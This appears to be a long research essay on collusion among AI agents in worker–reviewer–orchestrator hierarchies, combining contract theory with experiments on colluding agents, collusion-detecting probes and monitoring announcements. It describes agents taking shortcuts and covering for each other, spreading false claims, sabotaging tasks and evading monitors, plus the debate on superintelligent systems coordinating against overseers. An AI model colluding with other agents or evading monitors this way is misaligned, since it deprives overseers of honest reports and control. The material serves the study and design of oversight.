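Selfish copies of the same AI agent might still collude if each treats its own choice as a sign of what the other will choose. Suppose two copies review each other's work and both have taken shortcuts. Each gets 3 points if both keep quiet and 1 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by reporting, whatever the other does. But if each believes the two will choose alike with probability *c*, it expects 3*c* points from silence and *c* + 5(1 − *c*) from reporting, so silence looks better when *c* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to take this correlation into account when neither choice causes the other, and it is not known how far language models would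 do so.

Rewards still work to some extent against copies like these. If the principal raises the payoff for being the only one to report from 5 to 18, the copies need a 90% chance of choosing alike for collusion to pay. The same increase would have no effect on copies that really do share an aim and don't care about points.

There are also good reasons to doubt that copies will choose alike. The worker has read the code and the reviewer has read the test results, so to predict the other's choice, each would have to guess what it would do with information it doesn't have. Language models also choose their words partly at random. In one of Mohsin and Rahman's experiments, agents running on a single model received the same kind of invitation to collude and were told the decision was theirs. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. If their choices had been independent, two agents picked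 at random would have chosen alike 64% of the time. Partners in the same discussion probably agreed more often, since they faced the same case and could talk, but shared weights clearly did not guarantee the same choice.

To collude, an agent also has to know that its counterpart is willing. Keeping identities secret makes this harder, but *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can still recognise partners through the messages they are permitted to send.

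Rewards can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't pursue them, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned them. If a reviewer sometimes reports faults, for any reason, and is rewarded for it, it will come to do so more often. The premise about rewards is more plausible for a model that has stopped learning, or for one that behaves well during training to protect its aims.

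A reviewer also may not know whether it is being tested. The principal could have planted the shortcut it sees, or restarted it from a saved state to see how it responds to variations. If the principal plants enough shortcuts, staying silent becomes too risky for any reviewer that has something to lose. A single agent may lose nothing by being restarted, but when the reviewers are copies of one model, evidence against one is evidence against all of them, and the principal can withdraw the model from every review. This threat is weaker if a capable model can tell planted faults from real ones, or if the principal has no other model to use.

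### Whether many capable systems would act as one

The argument about copies is part of an older dispute over whether superintelligent systems could check one another. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2022 essay, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that they could. He was answering the claim that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and act as one. To refute that claim, he only needs to show that some arrangements make collusion impractical.

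Drexler argues that collusion is easy when a few similar systems talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It becomes fragile when many participants have different histories and opposed objectives, information flows only through narrow channels, each decision stands alone, and a single defector can ruin the plan. He adds that developers already have ordinary reasons to build systems this way, because competing proposals and varied critics improve answers, and a fixed model that starts each problem afresh gives more stable results.

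Adding participants makes collusion harder only if they differ. Suppose each of 20 reviewers has a 10% chance of exposing a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 keep quiet is about 12%. If they are copies that always choose alike, it is 90%, the same as for a single reviewer. Drexler accepts that for some purposes a designer has to treat several copies as one source of information. He thinks some constraints work even on copies. For example, a designer can deny them a shared clock, which makes it hard to time a joint action, or rerun them from checkpoints to probe how they would have behaved.

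Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, thinks this underestimates the systems. He replied that if 20 entities far smarter than their overseers can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to expect a clever arrangement to make them betray each other. Each could model the range of minds the others might have and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. Their goals could differ as long as they were not directly opposed. People would be left out of the bargain because they can't model the AIs well enough. If they could, Yudkowsky said, they would not need several AIs, since they could negotiate with one or build one they knew would cooperate.

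Drexler did not think this counted against his proposal. He said that the space of intelligent systems is much wider than the space of minds, and that a system can perform a task at a superintelligent level without pursuing goals in the world. He thought that dismissing a promising approach requires something close to a theorem, which is far more than general remarks about smart entities.

Yudkowsky granted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but he doubted that such systems could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones. He would rather build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem than a set of AIs that watch each other for deception, because the watchers have to think about minds and deception all the time.

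Other critics accept that Drexler's designs could exist but question how likely they are to work. They say that copies of an AI might have no reason to defect if each counts the others as extensions of itself, and that nobody knows how to build copies that don't. They add that models that work over the internet are hard to keep apart, and that language models all learn from much the same text. Drexler answered that these points show only that some arrangements would fail. The critics found this reply unhelpful because developers must choose among approaches by their chances of success.

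Drexler seems to be right on the narrow logical question, since no one in the exchange showed that collusion is inevitable. His argument offers little reassurance to a company whose worker and reviewer run on the same model, share a message board and have worked together for months, because that company has met almost none of his conditions. Some people who find Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups still expect that two unconstrained players would almost certainly collude as they approach superintelligence. Yudkowsky's reply concerns systems much smarter than their overseers, so it has little bearing on current agents, which often fail to coordinate even when told to.

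### Private channels, persuasion and position

The broadest set of tests on current agents is *Colosseum*, which Nakamura and colleagues published in February 2026. Its agents share one of three jobs and discuss their plans over several rounds of messages before acting. In the first job, each agent privately knows its own skills and available hours and picks a software ticket to work on. The team loses points if two agents pick the same ticket. In the second, hospital departments schedule patients while a separate agent, the provisioner, moves supplies between them. In the third, agents arrange meetings.

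To measure collusion in agents' actions, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's *regret*, the extra reward it could have earned by making its best choice while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. It is positive when the suspected colluders did better for themselves than the others did. A language model separately reads the messages and scores them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. On a sample of 36 transcripts, its scores agreed with human raters' scores about as well as the raters' scores agreed with each other.

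To test whether agents collude without being instructed to (unprompted collusion), the experimenters gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel. They described it in the same neutral terms as the public one and changed nothing else. Across 19 models, the score for collusive talk rose by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval of −0.52 to 1.19 included zero, so the gain was not reliable.

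Even the increase in collusive talk may overstate the problem. On the simplest of the model judge's three scales, a score of 2 covers mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a rise of half a point could reflect more of that coordination. In a message that Nakamura and colleagues print from an unprompted run, an agent claims a high-priority task that suits it and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work, which a principal would welcome. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having another channel to talk on.

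The evidence was stronger for GPT-4.1-mini, which the experimenters picked because it had shown a large gain in the first tests. They ran it 50 times with and without the private channel, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. Because of how they picked the model, this result justifies more tests but can't be generalized to other models.

When the two agents had only the private channel, 11 of the 19 models showed a larger coalition advantage than in ordinary runs. That rose to 15 when the agents were also told to maximise their joint reward. In a test with the model Kimi K2, simply telling colluders to maximise their joint reward gave them a larger advantage than urging them to deceive and manipulate.

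Kimi K2 was also a clear case of agents planning to collude but not acting on the plan. The colluders made no significant gain even when Nakamura and colleagues let them choose first, before other agents could take the best tickets. They failed to take better choices that were available. This is reassuring for a principal today, but the agents were limited by their competence, which is likely to improve.

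The experimenters also told colluders to persuade the rest of the team using three tactics: presenting poor choices as helpful advice, claiming authority, or offering favours and then asking for something back. They tried each tactic with three models on three communication networks. Misleading advice and claims of authority each reduced the colluders' average regret in five of the nine combinations, and offers of favours did so in three. In the worst cases, claims of authority and offers of favours raised the colluders' regret to more than two and a half times its usual level, because the colluders chose the same ticket and collided. With only five runs for each combination, the differences between tactics are not very informative.

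The shape of the network had a clearer effect on false claims. In the meeting task, several colluders spread the story that a colleague was away all week. When they all named the same colleague, in most networks belief in the story typically rose roughly in line with the number of agents repeating it. When each colluder named a different colleague, belief often stayed low in networks where every agent was at most two steps from every other, because honest agents could check with their neighbours. In a separate test, showing all agents an unalterable record of the colleague's real availability cut the number who believed the story from 8 in 40 to none.

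An agent's position also mattered. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the provisioner achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. When the aim was sabotage, coalitions with the provisioner raised the whole system's regret from the usual 0.04–0.09 to between 0.16 and 0.3, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. An orchestrator holds a similar position in a software team, since the other agents depend on what it passes on. However, the agents in *Colosseum* are colleagues on a one-off job, and none reviews another's work for a principal, so the paper doesn't test a chain of command.

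Auditing the private channel nearly eliminated the gains from instructed collusion. When an auditor running on the same model as the agents read their private messages and posted any secret coordination on the public board, the coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. But the auditor had instructions to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, whether or not it harmed anyone. A principal that copied this design would also expose honest coordination and lose some of the benefit of letting agents talk.

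### Telling agents that someone is watching

The August 2026 pricing study, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, found that telling agents their messages would be read did little to deter collusion. Its sellers received various additions to their basic instruction to maximise profit. In the results below, a profit gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion.

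| Condition | Average price | Profit gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| "Behaviour will be monitored" | $1.62 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| "Thoughts will be monitored" | $1.72 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| Both announcements | $1.57 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |
| Instruction to avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 ± 0.28 |
| Fines from a "warden" agent | $1.64 | 0.39 ± 0.22 |

Announcing that someone would monitor behaviour may have helped slightly, but the intervals overlap. Telling the sellers not to collude lowered their profits but raised prices almost to the monopoly level, so customers were worse off. The instruction seems to have made the model worse at pricing. The larger GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions.

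In one condition, the sellers' instructions hinted at collusive practices without asking for collusion. Telling these sellers that someone would monitor the reasoning they write before answering significantly increased collusion, but their reasoning looked no more collusive than it did without the warning.

Another test suggests why reading that reasoning might not have helped. The experimenters directly altered the model's internal activity, which made its profit gain range from 0.01 to 0.78. A model that judged the written reasoning estimated the likelihood of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. A principal that relies on a reviewer's stated reasons could miss a large change in the reviewer's behavior.

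These results are limited evidence about real monitoring. The announcements were sentences in a prompt, and no action followed them. Even the warden's fines came to only a few per cent of profits, and a loss that small deters collusion only if discovery is close to certain. A small model in a pricing game is also very different from a reviewer in a hierarchy. Still, the results give a principal a reason not to treat a warning alone as a safeguard.

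Warning agents about a monitor can also make it less effective. Mohsin and Rahman told agents in a committee that a monitor was reading their messages and their internal activity. With its alarm threshold unchanged, the monitor detected 71% of collusion attempts, down from 87% without the warning, and 55% when the colluders also had instructions to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

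### What collusion detectors respond to

The monitor in that experiment was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model writes. Earlier studies reported that probes could tell colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. In those studies, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested this in November 2026 by adding agents that resembled colluders in some respect but were not colluding.

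The rebuilt version of the published detector could barely tell colluders from agents that refused to collude. It also flagged 76% of agents that used a private channel for an honest purpose, compared with 19% of agents with no special instructions. If a hierarchy lets its workers and reviewers confer privately, such a detector would mostly detect that they had conferred, whether or not they had colluded.

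Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe on examples that included the look-alikes. Before the committee voted, it caught 86% of attempts while raising false alarms in 1% of other discussions. Its success still depended heavily on the instruction. The probe scored a colluder higher than an agent that had refused to collude essentially every time. When the experimenters removed the instruction from the text the model was processing, that rate fell to 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

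They trained another probe only on agents that had received the same invitation and made their own choices. It kept more of its accuracy without the instruction, at 73%, so the model's internal activity carries some trace of the decision itself. But at best it caught only 45% of attempts at the same 1% rate of false alarms. If a company reviewed 10,000 changes and the agents colluded on 100 of them, the probe would catch 45 of the 100 and raise 99 false alarms, so more than two thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

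Reading the public discussion is no substitute. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the bad option in public before the vote. Most of these silent attempts failed, so the principal would have missed many harmless plots and some that did damage. Even a classifier that knew which option every member had supported in every round caught only 5% of attempts at the 1% rate.

The committee experiments also give some evidence that a common goal can replace an agreement. Agents that had the goal but believed they were acting alone voted for the bad option about as often as colluders with partners and a private channel. Talking to each other did not make the colluders more likely to vote as instructed. This comparison covers only the agents' own votes, though, and a private channel might still help colluders win over the rest of a group.

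Nearly all of this concerns instructed collusion, and detectors tuned to it may not work on collusion that arises without instructions. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to transcripts from Shi and colleagues' mutual-review game, in which agents had come to approve each other's work without being told to. The probe did no better than chance. A simple word-counting classifier did well, because the agents had openly discussed what they were doing. For unprompted collusion like this, a principal may at present learn more by reading the agents' messages than by examining their internal activity.

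The hardest case is a goal that is in the agents' weights but not in any prompt, as the argument from copies assumes. When Mohsin and Rahman tested their probes on agents they had trained to collude, the better probe ranked the colluding agents above honestly trained ones almost perfectly. At its usual threshold, it flagged every colluding group, but also 21% of the honestly trained groups and 28% of the unmodified ones. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. A principal could improve these figures by resetting the thresholds using groups it knows to be honest, but it has no such groups if all its agents are copies with the same hidden goal.

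## Should the principal deal with workers directly or through an orchestrator?

In Tirole's model, the principal sets the pay of both the worker and the reviewer. Companies that run AI agents often leave such decisions to an orchestrator, which chooses what each worker does, how much computing time it gets and whether its result is good enough to pass on. Economists call this *delegation*, meaning that the principal deals only with a middle party, which sets the terms for everyone below it. Under *central contracting*, the principal sets the terms for every agent and hears from each of them. The middle party in the economic models is a supervisor, manager or expert who does an orchestrator's job and usually knows more about the worker than the principal does.

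### What the revelation principle guarantees

By the *revelation principle*, central contracting can achieve anything that delegation can, which seems to settle the choice in its favour. However many offers and replies pass through a hierarchy, the principal could instead ask every agent for its private information, work out what the hierarchy would have done with that information, and order exactly that. Lying to the principal would then have the same effect as acting in the hierarchy as though one's information were different. If no agent could gain by doing that in the hierarchy, none can gain by lying to the principal.

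The argument assumes that the principal can take in every report without effort and will keep its promises. It also assumes that each agent decides for itself what to report, which is not true when agents collude. Suppose two workers bid for a repair, and the lower bidder gets the job at the price the other bid. If their costs are 20 and 40 and they bid separately, each does best to bid its true cost, and the principal pays 40. If they can make a side contract, the worker with the higher cost bids 100, and the two share the extra 60 that the principal pays.

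Delegation already allows for a deal between the orchestrator and the worker, but Mookherjee points out that whether this makes it safer depends on how the agents bargain. If they strike deals in the same way under both structures, the principal can imitate delegation by offering the worker a contract with no work and no pay, which leaves the worker to deal with the orchestrator. Central contracting then does at least as well as delegation, even when the agents collude.

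In 1998, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort assumed that the bargaining does change with the structure, and reached a conclusion more favourable to delegation. In their model, two workers do tasks that are useless without each other, and each worker's cost is either low or high. The workers bargain as equals under central contracting, but under delegation one of them makes the other a final offer. The principal earns the same profit under both structures unless it has to treat the workers alike or can track only their total cost. In those cases delegation does better, because controlling collusion in this model requires treating the workers differently, which delegation does automatically. Mookherjee doubts that the bargaining would change this way, since nothing forces a hidden deal to follow the official chain of command. Two copies of one model may well bargain as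 equals even if one of them is called the orchestrator.

### A second layer of rent

Delegation can reduce the principal's profit even without collusion. Suppose a finished repair is worth 100 points to the company. The worker's cost is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only the worker knows it. If the company deals with the worker directly, its best offer is 50. The worker accepts half the time, so the company expects a profit of 25.

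Now suppose the company promises an orchestrator 50 for a finished repair, and the orchestrator knows no more about the worker's cost than the company does. If the orchestrator offered the worker the full 50, it would keep nothing, so it offers 25. The worker accepts only a quarter of the time, and the company's expected profit falls to 12.5. No other promise would earn the company more. The company was already offering less than the repair was worth to limit the worker's information rent, and the orchestrator cuts the offer again to make its own profit. Economists call this *double marginalization of rents*. An AI worker may not be able to turn down a job, but it can report that the job is impossible or hand in poor work, which costs the company about as much.

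The company can avoid the loss by selling the job to the orchestrator for 25 in advance and promising it the full 100 for a finished repair. The orchestrator's best offer to the worker is then 50, so it breaks even on average and the company again earns 25. But the orchestrator has to agree before it learns anything about the worker's cost, and it has to be able to lose 25 points half the time, which an orchestrator with limited liability can't do.

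The company can also observe what the orchestrator pays the worker. Suppose it reimburses that payment and gives the orchestrator a tenth of what is left of the 100 points. The orchestrator now does best when the company does best, so it offers 50. The company expects to keep 22.5 points, and giving the orchestrator a smaller share would bring that closer to 25.

Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein proved a more general result in the 1990s for an orchestrator that also does part of the work. This orchestrator earns a rent on the work it does itself, so it tends to keep too much of the work. The principal can correct this by paying it a salary plus a fraction of the revenue left after it pays the worker. If the orchestrator's cost per unit of work is equally likely to be anything from zero up to some limit, the right fraction is one half. The orchestrator then bears the full cost of its own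 effort but only half of the worker's pay, so it passes on more of the work. In this model, the principal loses nothing by delegating if the orchestrator is risk-neutral, can bear losses and signs its contract before it deals with the worker.

Hidden payments undo this remedy. If an orchestrator bears only a tenth of the worker's pay, raising that pay from 50 to 90 points costs it 4 points. The worker gains 40 and can hand back 20. To prevent this, the company has to see any favours the orchestrator gets in return, as well as the official payment.

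Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Delegated Contracting*, study a principal that can't talk to the worker but can limit the offers the orchestrator may make. If the orchestrator works for a division that likes to spend, for example, the principal does best to cap expected spending and leave the orchestrator free below the cap. Delegation also restricts which arrangements will work. Suppose a job pays 3 or 9 with equal probability, depending on something only the orchestrator knows, and costs the worker 5. Under central contracting, the worker can commit before it learns the pay, and it will, because the average is 6. Under delegation, the orchestrator's offer reveals the pay, so the worker refuses an offer of 3. A delegated arrangement must therefore be acceptable to the worker in every case, and it must also give the worker no reason to lie in any of them. Thereze and Vaidya show that these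 are the only extra requirements, provided that the principal can see and enforce the terms. Their model leaves out secret side contracts.

### A worker that can refuse

Under central contracting, a worker that refuses the orchestrator's side contract can still deal with the principal on the principal's terms. The orchestrator has to offer at least as much as the worker would get by refusing, so the principal can use its own offer to strengthen the worker's position. The principal can't do this under delegation, because a worker that refuses the orchestrator's side contract gets nothing.

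In the repair example, suppose the company still promises the orchestrator 50 but lets a worker that dislikes the orchestrator's offer do the repair for the company directly at 50. The orchestrator then has to pass on the whole 50 instead of offering 25, so the worker never needs to go to the company, and the company's expected profit returns to 25.

*Weak Ex Ante Collusion and Design of Supervisory Institutions* (Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari, 2014) proves a general version. In its model, a principal can do as well through an orchestrator as by dealing with everyone directly, but only if the worker can appeal to the principal, who then hears both sides. The paper compares this to a taxpayer's right to appeal an assessment and an employee's right to take a manager's evaluation to an ombudsman. The reverse arrangement also works, with the principal dealing only with the worker but sometimes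 consulting the orchestrator, depending on what the worker reports.

So far, the orchestrator has done no harm but added no value, since the company could earn 25 without it. It can add value through what it knows about the worker. In *Consulting collusive experts* (Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari, 2020), the expert has an imperfect indication of the worker's cost, and the two can collude before either has agreed to take part. Delegating to the expert is then always worse for the principal than doing without it. Consulting the expert under central contracting is usually worthwhile, as long as the principal can vary how much work to buy. Because of its information, the expert expects some changes in the amount of work to cost less than the principal expects, and others to cost more, so the principal can find a combination of changes that benefits both.

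Another result from this model is relevant to copies. An expert that cares about the worker's gains hurts the principal under central contracting, because it colludes more readily, but helps the principal under delegation. In the repair example, an orchestrator that valued the worker's points as much as its own would pass on the full 50, and the second layer of rent would disappear. The company would still be no better off than without an orchestrator.

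The right to refuse is weaker if the orchestrator can threaten the worker. The results above assume that when the two fail to agree, each does what is best for itself. Mookherjee and Tsumagari later found that if either can commit to punishing the other for refusing, the principal gains from consulting the expert only if the expert has more bargaining power than the worker.

### Why the results conflict

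In *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (2003), Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort found that delegation and central contracting are equally good, and that giving the worker a better alternative does not help the principal. In their model, the worker's cost is either low or high, and the supervisor sees one of two signals about it and can report anything.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that the principal in their setting gives up nothing by delegating, because the supervisor doesn't know the worker's cost for certain. To learn it, the supervisor has to leave the worker a rent, which it can reduce by choosing false reports that don't quite maximise the pair's joint gain. This makes their collusion less efficient, which helps the principal. If the worker can already count on a high payoff from the principal, the supervisor has to match it to get the worker's cooperation.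 But the supervisor then has less reason to choose such reports, so the pair colludes more efficiently. In their setting, this second effect rules out any benefit to the principal from offering the worker a better alternative.

Small changes to the model can upset that balance. *Mechanism Design with Collusive Supervision* (Celik, 2009) studies a worker with three possible costs and a supervisor that can sometimes rule out one or more of them. In this model, delegating to the supervisor is worse than having no supervisor, and contracting with both is better. The two models are otherwise mostly alike, and Mookherjee admits that it is hard to give a simple intuition for why their results differ. A company should not rely on the earlier theorem, since it fails when a third possible cost is added.

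The timing of the agents' first contact seems a better guide. In both of these models, the supervisor and the worker decide separately whether to take part and can collude only afterwards. This lets the principal recover some of the supervisor's expected gains from collusion in advance, by offering it less attractive terms. If the two can agree beforehand on whether to take part, they will reject any terms that leave them with a joint loss. An orchestrator and a worker that have never met seem closer to the first case. Copies of one model, or agents with a shared memory, are closer to the second case, which favours central contracting, if each can predict what the other will do before they exchange a message.

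Whether the company should delegate also depends on whether the job needs both workers. Mookherjee and Tsumagari compared dealing directly with two workers and delegating to a third party that knows both workers' costs. Suppose again that a finished job is worth 100 and that each worker's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the job needs both workers, the company can expect at most 4.2 by dealing with them directly and 7.4 by delegating. If either worker could do the whole job, it can expect 41.7 by dealing with them directly and 38.5 by delegating.

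When a job needs both workers, one that exaggerates its cost also hurts the other by making the job less likely to go ahead. An orchestrator responsible for both takes this into account and asks for less. When the workers are interchangeable, exaggeration by one helps the other, and putting both under one orchestrator removes the competition between them. These figures are for the case without collusion, but Mookherjee and Tsumagari found that the ranking is the same with collusion. They also found that delegating to one of the workers is always worse than dealing with both directly, so an orchestrator that hands out work should preferably not do any of the work itself.

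### Letting a worker opt out of review

Motta (2009), in *Collusion and Selective Supervision*, showed that a principal can eliminate the cost of collusion by letting the worker bypass the supervisor in some cases. In the earlier example of the easy repair, hiding high productivity was worth 0.275 to the worker, the reviewer found proof 60% of the time, and a reviewer with limited liability was worth nothing to the company if the reviewer received bribes in full.

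Now suppose the worker has a choice before it meets the reviewer. It can declare that the job is easy, put in full effort without a review and receive 0.11 above the cost of that effort. Or it can go through review, where the reviewer earns 0.275 for proof that the job was easy. A worker that chose review for an easy job would escape detection 40% of the time and expect to gain 0.4 × 0.275 = 0.11, so it loses nothing by declaring. Only workers with hard jobs choose review, so the reviewer never finds proof of an easy one and the company never pays the reward. The company's total loss falls from 0.125 to 0.065, the same as with an incorruptible reviewer.

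The menu fails if the worker and reviewer can make a deal before the worker chooses. If they go through review, they receive 0.275 together whatever the reviewer finds, because the reward for proof equals the rent the worker keeps without it. If the worker declares an easy job, they receive only 0.11. So the worker will choose review, and the two will share the difference. Motta's result therefore depends on collusion starting only after both agents have agreed to take part.

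Burlando and Motta's *Collusion and the Organisation of the Firm* interprets such a menu as a choice between two kinds of job. A worker can be an independent contractor, who is unsupervised and has no say in decisions, or an employee, who is supervised and has a say. For AI agents, the menu suits questions about how hard a task is, because in these models the principal can see the worker's final output. Letting a worker opt out of tests on a payment service would be a mistake, because a bad repair there can look like a good one for months.

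### Choosing what the orchestrator learns

In the models above, the orchestrator's information is fixed, but a company that writes an orchestrator's prompt can choose what the orchestrator sees. *Collusion and delegation under information control* (Asseyer, 2020) gives an example in which hiding the right fact from the orchestrator makes collusion harmless.

The worker's cost is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the finished job is worth 2.5. Without a supervisor, the principal does best to offer 1 and expects a profit of 0.5. If it knew the cost, it would buy the job whenever the cost was 1 or 2 and expect a profit of 0.67. A supervisor that knows the cost exactly doesn't help, because it can agree with the worker to ask for the highest price the principal will pay.

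Suppose instead that the supervisor can tell when the cost is 2 but can't distinguish 1 from 3. The principal lets the supervisor choose what price to offer the worker. If the worker accepts, the supervisor receives 2 minus that price, and if the worker refuses, the supervisor pays a penalty of 1. When the supervisor knows the cost is 2, it offers 2 and breaks even. Otherwise it offers 1, gaining 1 if the cost is 1 and losing 1 if the cost is 3, so it also breaks even on average. The principal earns the full 0.67. The supervisor and worker can't gain by raising the price, because together they receive 2 for a finished job whatever the price is.

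A principal could create this kind of partial knowledge. In Asseyer's example, a project has two tasks, each of type *a* or type *b*, and the worker specialises in one type. The project costs 1 plus the number of tasks outside the worker's specialty. A supervisor that sees the project but not the specialty knows that a project with one task of each type costs 2, but can't tell whether a project with two tasks of the same type costs 1 or 3. A company could similarly show an orchestrator the full description of a task but hide which model will do it and how that model has performed before. The orchestrator would then be worse at matching workers to tasks, a loss that Asseyer's model leaves out because it has only one worker.

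The scheme needs a supervisor that can pay the penalty. In Asseyer's general model, delegation is as good as central contracting if the supervisor can absorb large losses or if the job is worth less than the worker's median cost. Central contracting is better if the supervisor can absorb only small losses and the job is valuable enough that the principal usually wants it done. The principal recovers money by sometimes imposing losses on the supervisor. Under delegation, it can do this only when the job isn't done, because a supervisor facing a loss on a finished job would demand an impossibly large bribe from the worker to prevent the job from being finished. If most jobs go ahead, the principal has too few opportunities to recover much.

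| Study | Main assumptions | Delegation compared with central contracting |
|---|---|---|
| Laffont and Martimort | Two workers, each with two possible costs; both tasks needed | Equal, or better if the principal must treat the workers alike |
| Faure-Grimaud and colleagues | One worker with two possible costs; collusion starts after agents agree to take part | Equal |
| Mookherjee and Tsumagari | Two workers; collusion can cover whether to take part | Worse if a worker is in charge; with a well-informed outsider, better when both tasks are needed and worse when workers are interchangeable |
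| Celik | One worker with three possible costs; collusion starts after agents agree to take part | Worse, even than having no supervisor |
| Motta | As in the two single-worker models above, but the worker can opt out of supervision | Worse; central contracting removes the cost of collusion |
| Mookherjee and colleagues | One worker; collusion can cover whether to take part | Worse, even than having no expert |
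| Asseyer | The principal chooses what the supervisor learns | Equal if the supervisor can bear large losses or the job has a low value; worse if it can bear little and the value is high |

### Why principals delegate anyway

Most of these results favor dealing with every worker directly, but they assume that the principal can read and use every report. The main reason for having an orchestrator is that the principal can't do this.

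Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein modelled this limit by allowing each agent only a fixed number of possible messages. Suppose either the orchestrator or the worker can do a task, and each has a cost equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each can tell the principal only whether its cost is above or below 0.5. If the principal picks the agent that reports the lower cost, and chooses at random when the reports match, the task costs 0.375 on average. If the worker instead reports to the orchestrator, which knows its own cost exactly, and the orchestrator decides who does the task, the average falls to 0.344. Better-chosen messages would narrow the gap but not close it.

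That saving has to outweigh the rent the orchestrator can extract. Melumad and colleagues proved that delegation is better than central contracting, no matter how many messages are available, if the principal can observe the orchestrator's dealings with the worker and the other conditions for costless delegation hold. If the principal can't observe those dealings, central contracting can be better even though communication is poorer.

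A principal can also delegate some decisions and keep others. Mookherjee and Tsumagari later considered separately who sets the terms, who communicates with whom, and who makes decisions about the work. When the principal can easily verify what agents tell each other, it does best to set everyone's terms itself but let the agents talk and decide among themselves. Mookherjee compares this to a large Japanese company in which headquarters employs every worker while teams solve problems on the shop floor. The arrangement seems well suited to AI agents, since a company can write one scoring rule for thousands of workers and keep transcripts of their messages. But a transcript doesn't show whether what the agents wrote was true, and it leaves out messages sent through channels the company doesn't know about.

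Delegation itself may also discourage collusion. *Preventing Collusion through Discretion* (2011) considers a manager that knows less than the workers it colludes with and would pay a penalty for breaking the agreement. Giving that manager more power compensates it for breaking the agreement. This could help with an orchestrator that has a reason to leave a collusive agreement, but it would give one that shares the workers' aims more power to pursue them.

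### The payment fix with a direct line to the company

Suppose the company leaves the double-charging fault to an orchestrator and credits it with 12 points for a finished repair. As before, the proper repair takes the worker 6 points of effort and the shortcut takes 1. The orchestrator offers the worker 2 points to write something that passes the tests. The worker can't reach anyone else, so it accepts, gains 1 point and leaves the orchestrator with 10.

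If the worker can report directly to the company and do the proper repair for 10 points, it would gain 4, so the orchestrator has to offer at least 5 for the shortcut. Both still do better with the shortcut than they would if the orchestrator honestly paid 10 for the proper repair and kept 2. Direct reporting changes how they divide the gain but doesn't make the shortcut unprofitable.

In the economic models, the right to refuse works when the orchestrator is unsure what the worker will accept. It therefore protects the company well against an orchestrator that gives every worker too small a budget, since a worker with a long repair can ask the company for more. It is not enough against the shortcut, because both agents know exactly what the shortcut saves. The company would also have to reward the worker for reporting it. The orchestrator would give up as much as 12 points to keep the worker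 quiet, which would leave the worker with 11 after the effort of the shortcut. Reporting would therefore have to be worth at least 11 points to the worker, 7 more than refusing. With a reward that large, the two agents could stage an improper instruction, report it and share the reward, much as they could plant a fault for a reviewer to find.

The direct line takes little of the company's attention if workers rarely use it, and in theory it works just by being available. This requires that the orchestrator cannot punish a worker for using it and that the worker knows what terms the company would offer. An orchestrator that writes the worker's entire prompt could leave out any mention of the line or the terms, so the company itself should add both to the prompt.

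If the company also sees the orchestrator's instructions, it can catch problems that the worker does not want to report. Reading the message that starts a worker on its task takes far less time than reading the whole transcript, and an instruction to handle only the cases covered by the tests would be easy to spot. The company could also forbid some instructions in advance, or set a minimum budget for repairs to the payment service, just as Thereze and Vaidya's principal limits the offers its delegate may make.

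An orchestrator and a worker can have an unwritten understanding even when the company can see the instructions. An orchestrator that expects the worker to take the shortcut can send a proper instruction with a tight deadline and accept whatever comes back. To detect this, the company has to compare the instruction and the budget with the work. For example, it can give the same instruction to a worker outside the orchestrator's control and see whether that worker delivers the proper repair.

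## Using secret incentives to make agreements fail

A worker and a reviewer must agree on terms before they can deceive the principal together, and parties that hide things from each other bargain badly. In *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, Laffont and Martimort (1997) brought this difficulty into the theory of collusion by studying agents that can talk and make binding deals, but that each know something the others don't.

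A worker that doesn't know how much the reviewer would lose by staying silent is like the company whose best offer for a repair worth 100 points was 50. With the same spread of possible losses, the reviewer would reject even the worker's best offer half the time, although a deal could nearly always benefit both.

Agents don't always have such secrets from each other, but a principal can create them. In Asseyer's model, the principal hides an existing fact about the worker from the supervisor. In other economists' models, the principal creates a new fact to hide by drawing payments at random and telling only some of the agents the result. Since this secret concerns pay, the agents can still know everything about the task.

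### Hiding what the reviewer stands to lose

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) studies a worker that can commit an offence and a reviewer that sees whether it did. Suppose the worker gains 1 from the offence and pays a penalty of 2 if the reviewer reports it. If the reviewer hides the offence, the principal finds out half the time, too late to punish the worker but in time to withhold the reviewer's wage *w*. Hiding an offence therefore costs the reviewer 0.5*w* on average, so it accepts any larger bribe.

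A worker that knows the wage offers slightly more than 0.5*w* and keeps the rest of its gain. The offence is profitable until 0.5*w* reaches 1, so the wage has to be 2.

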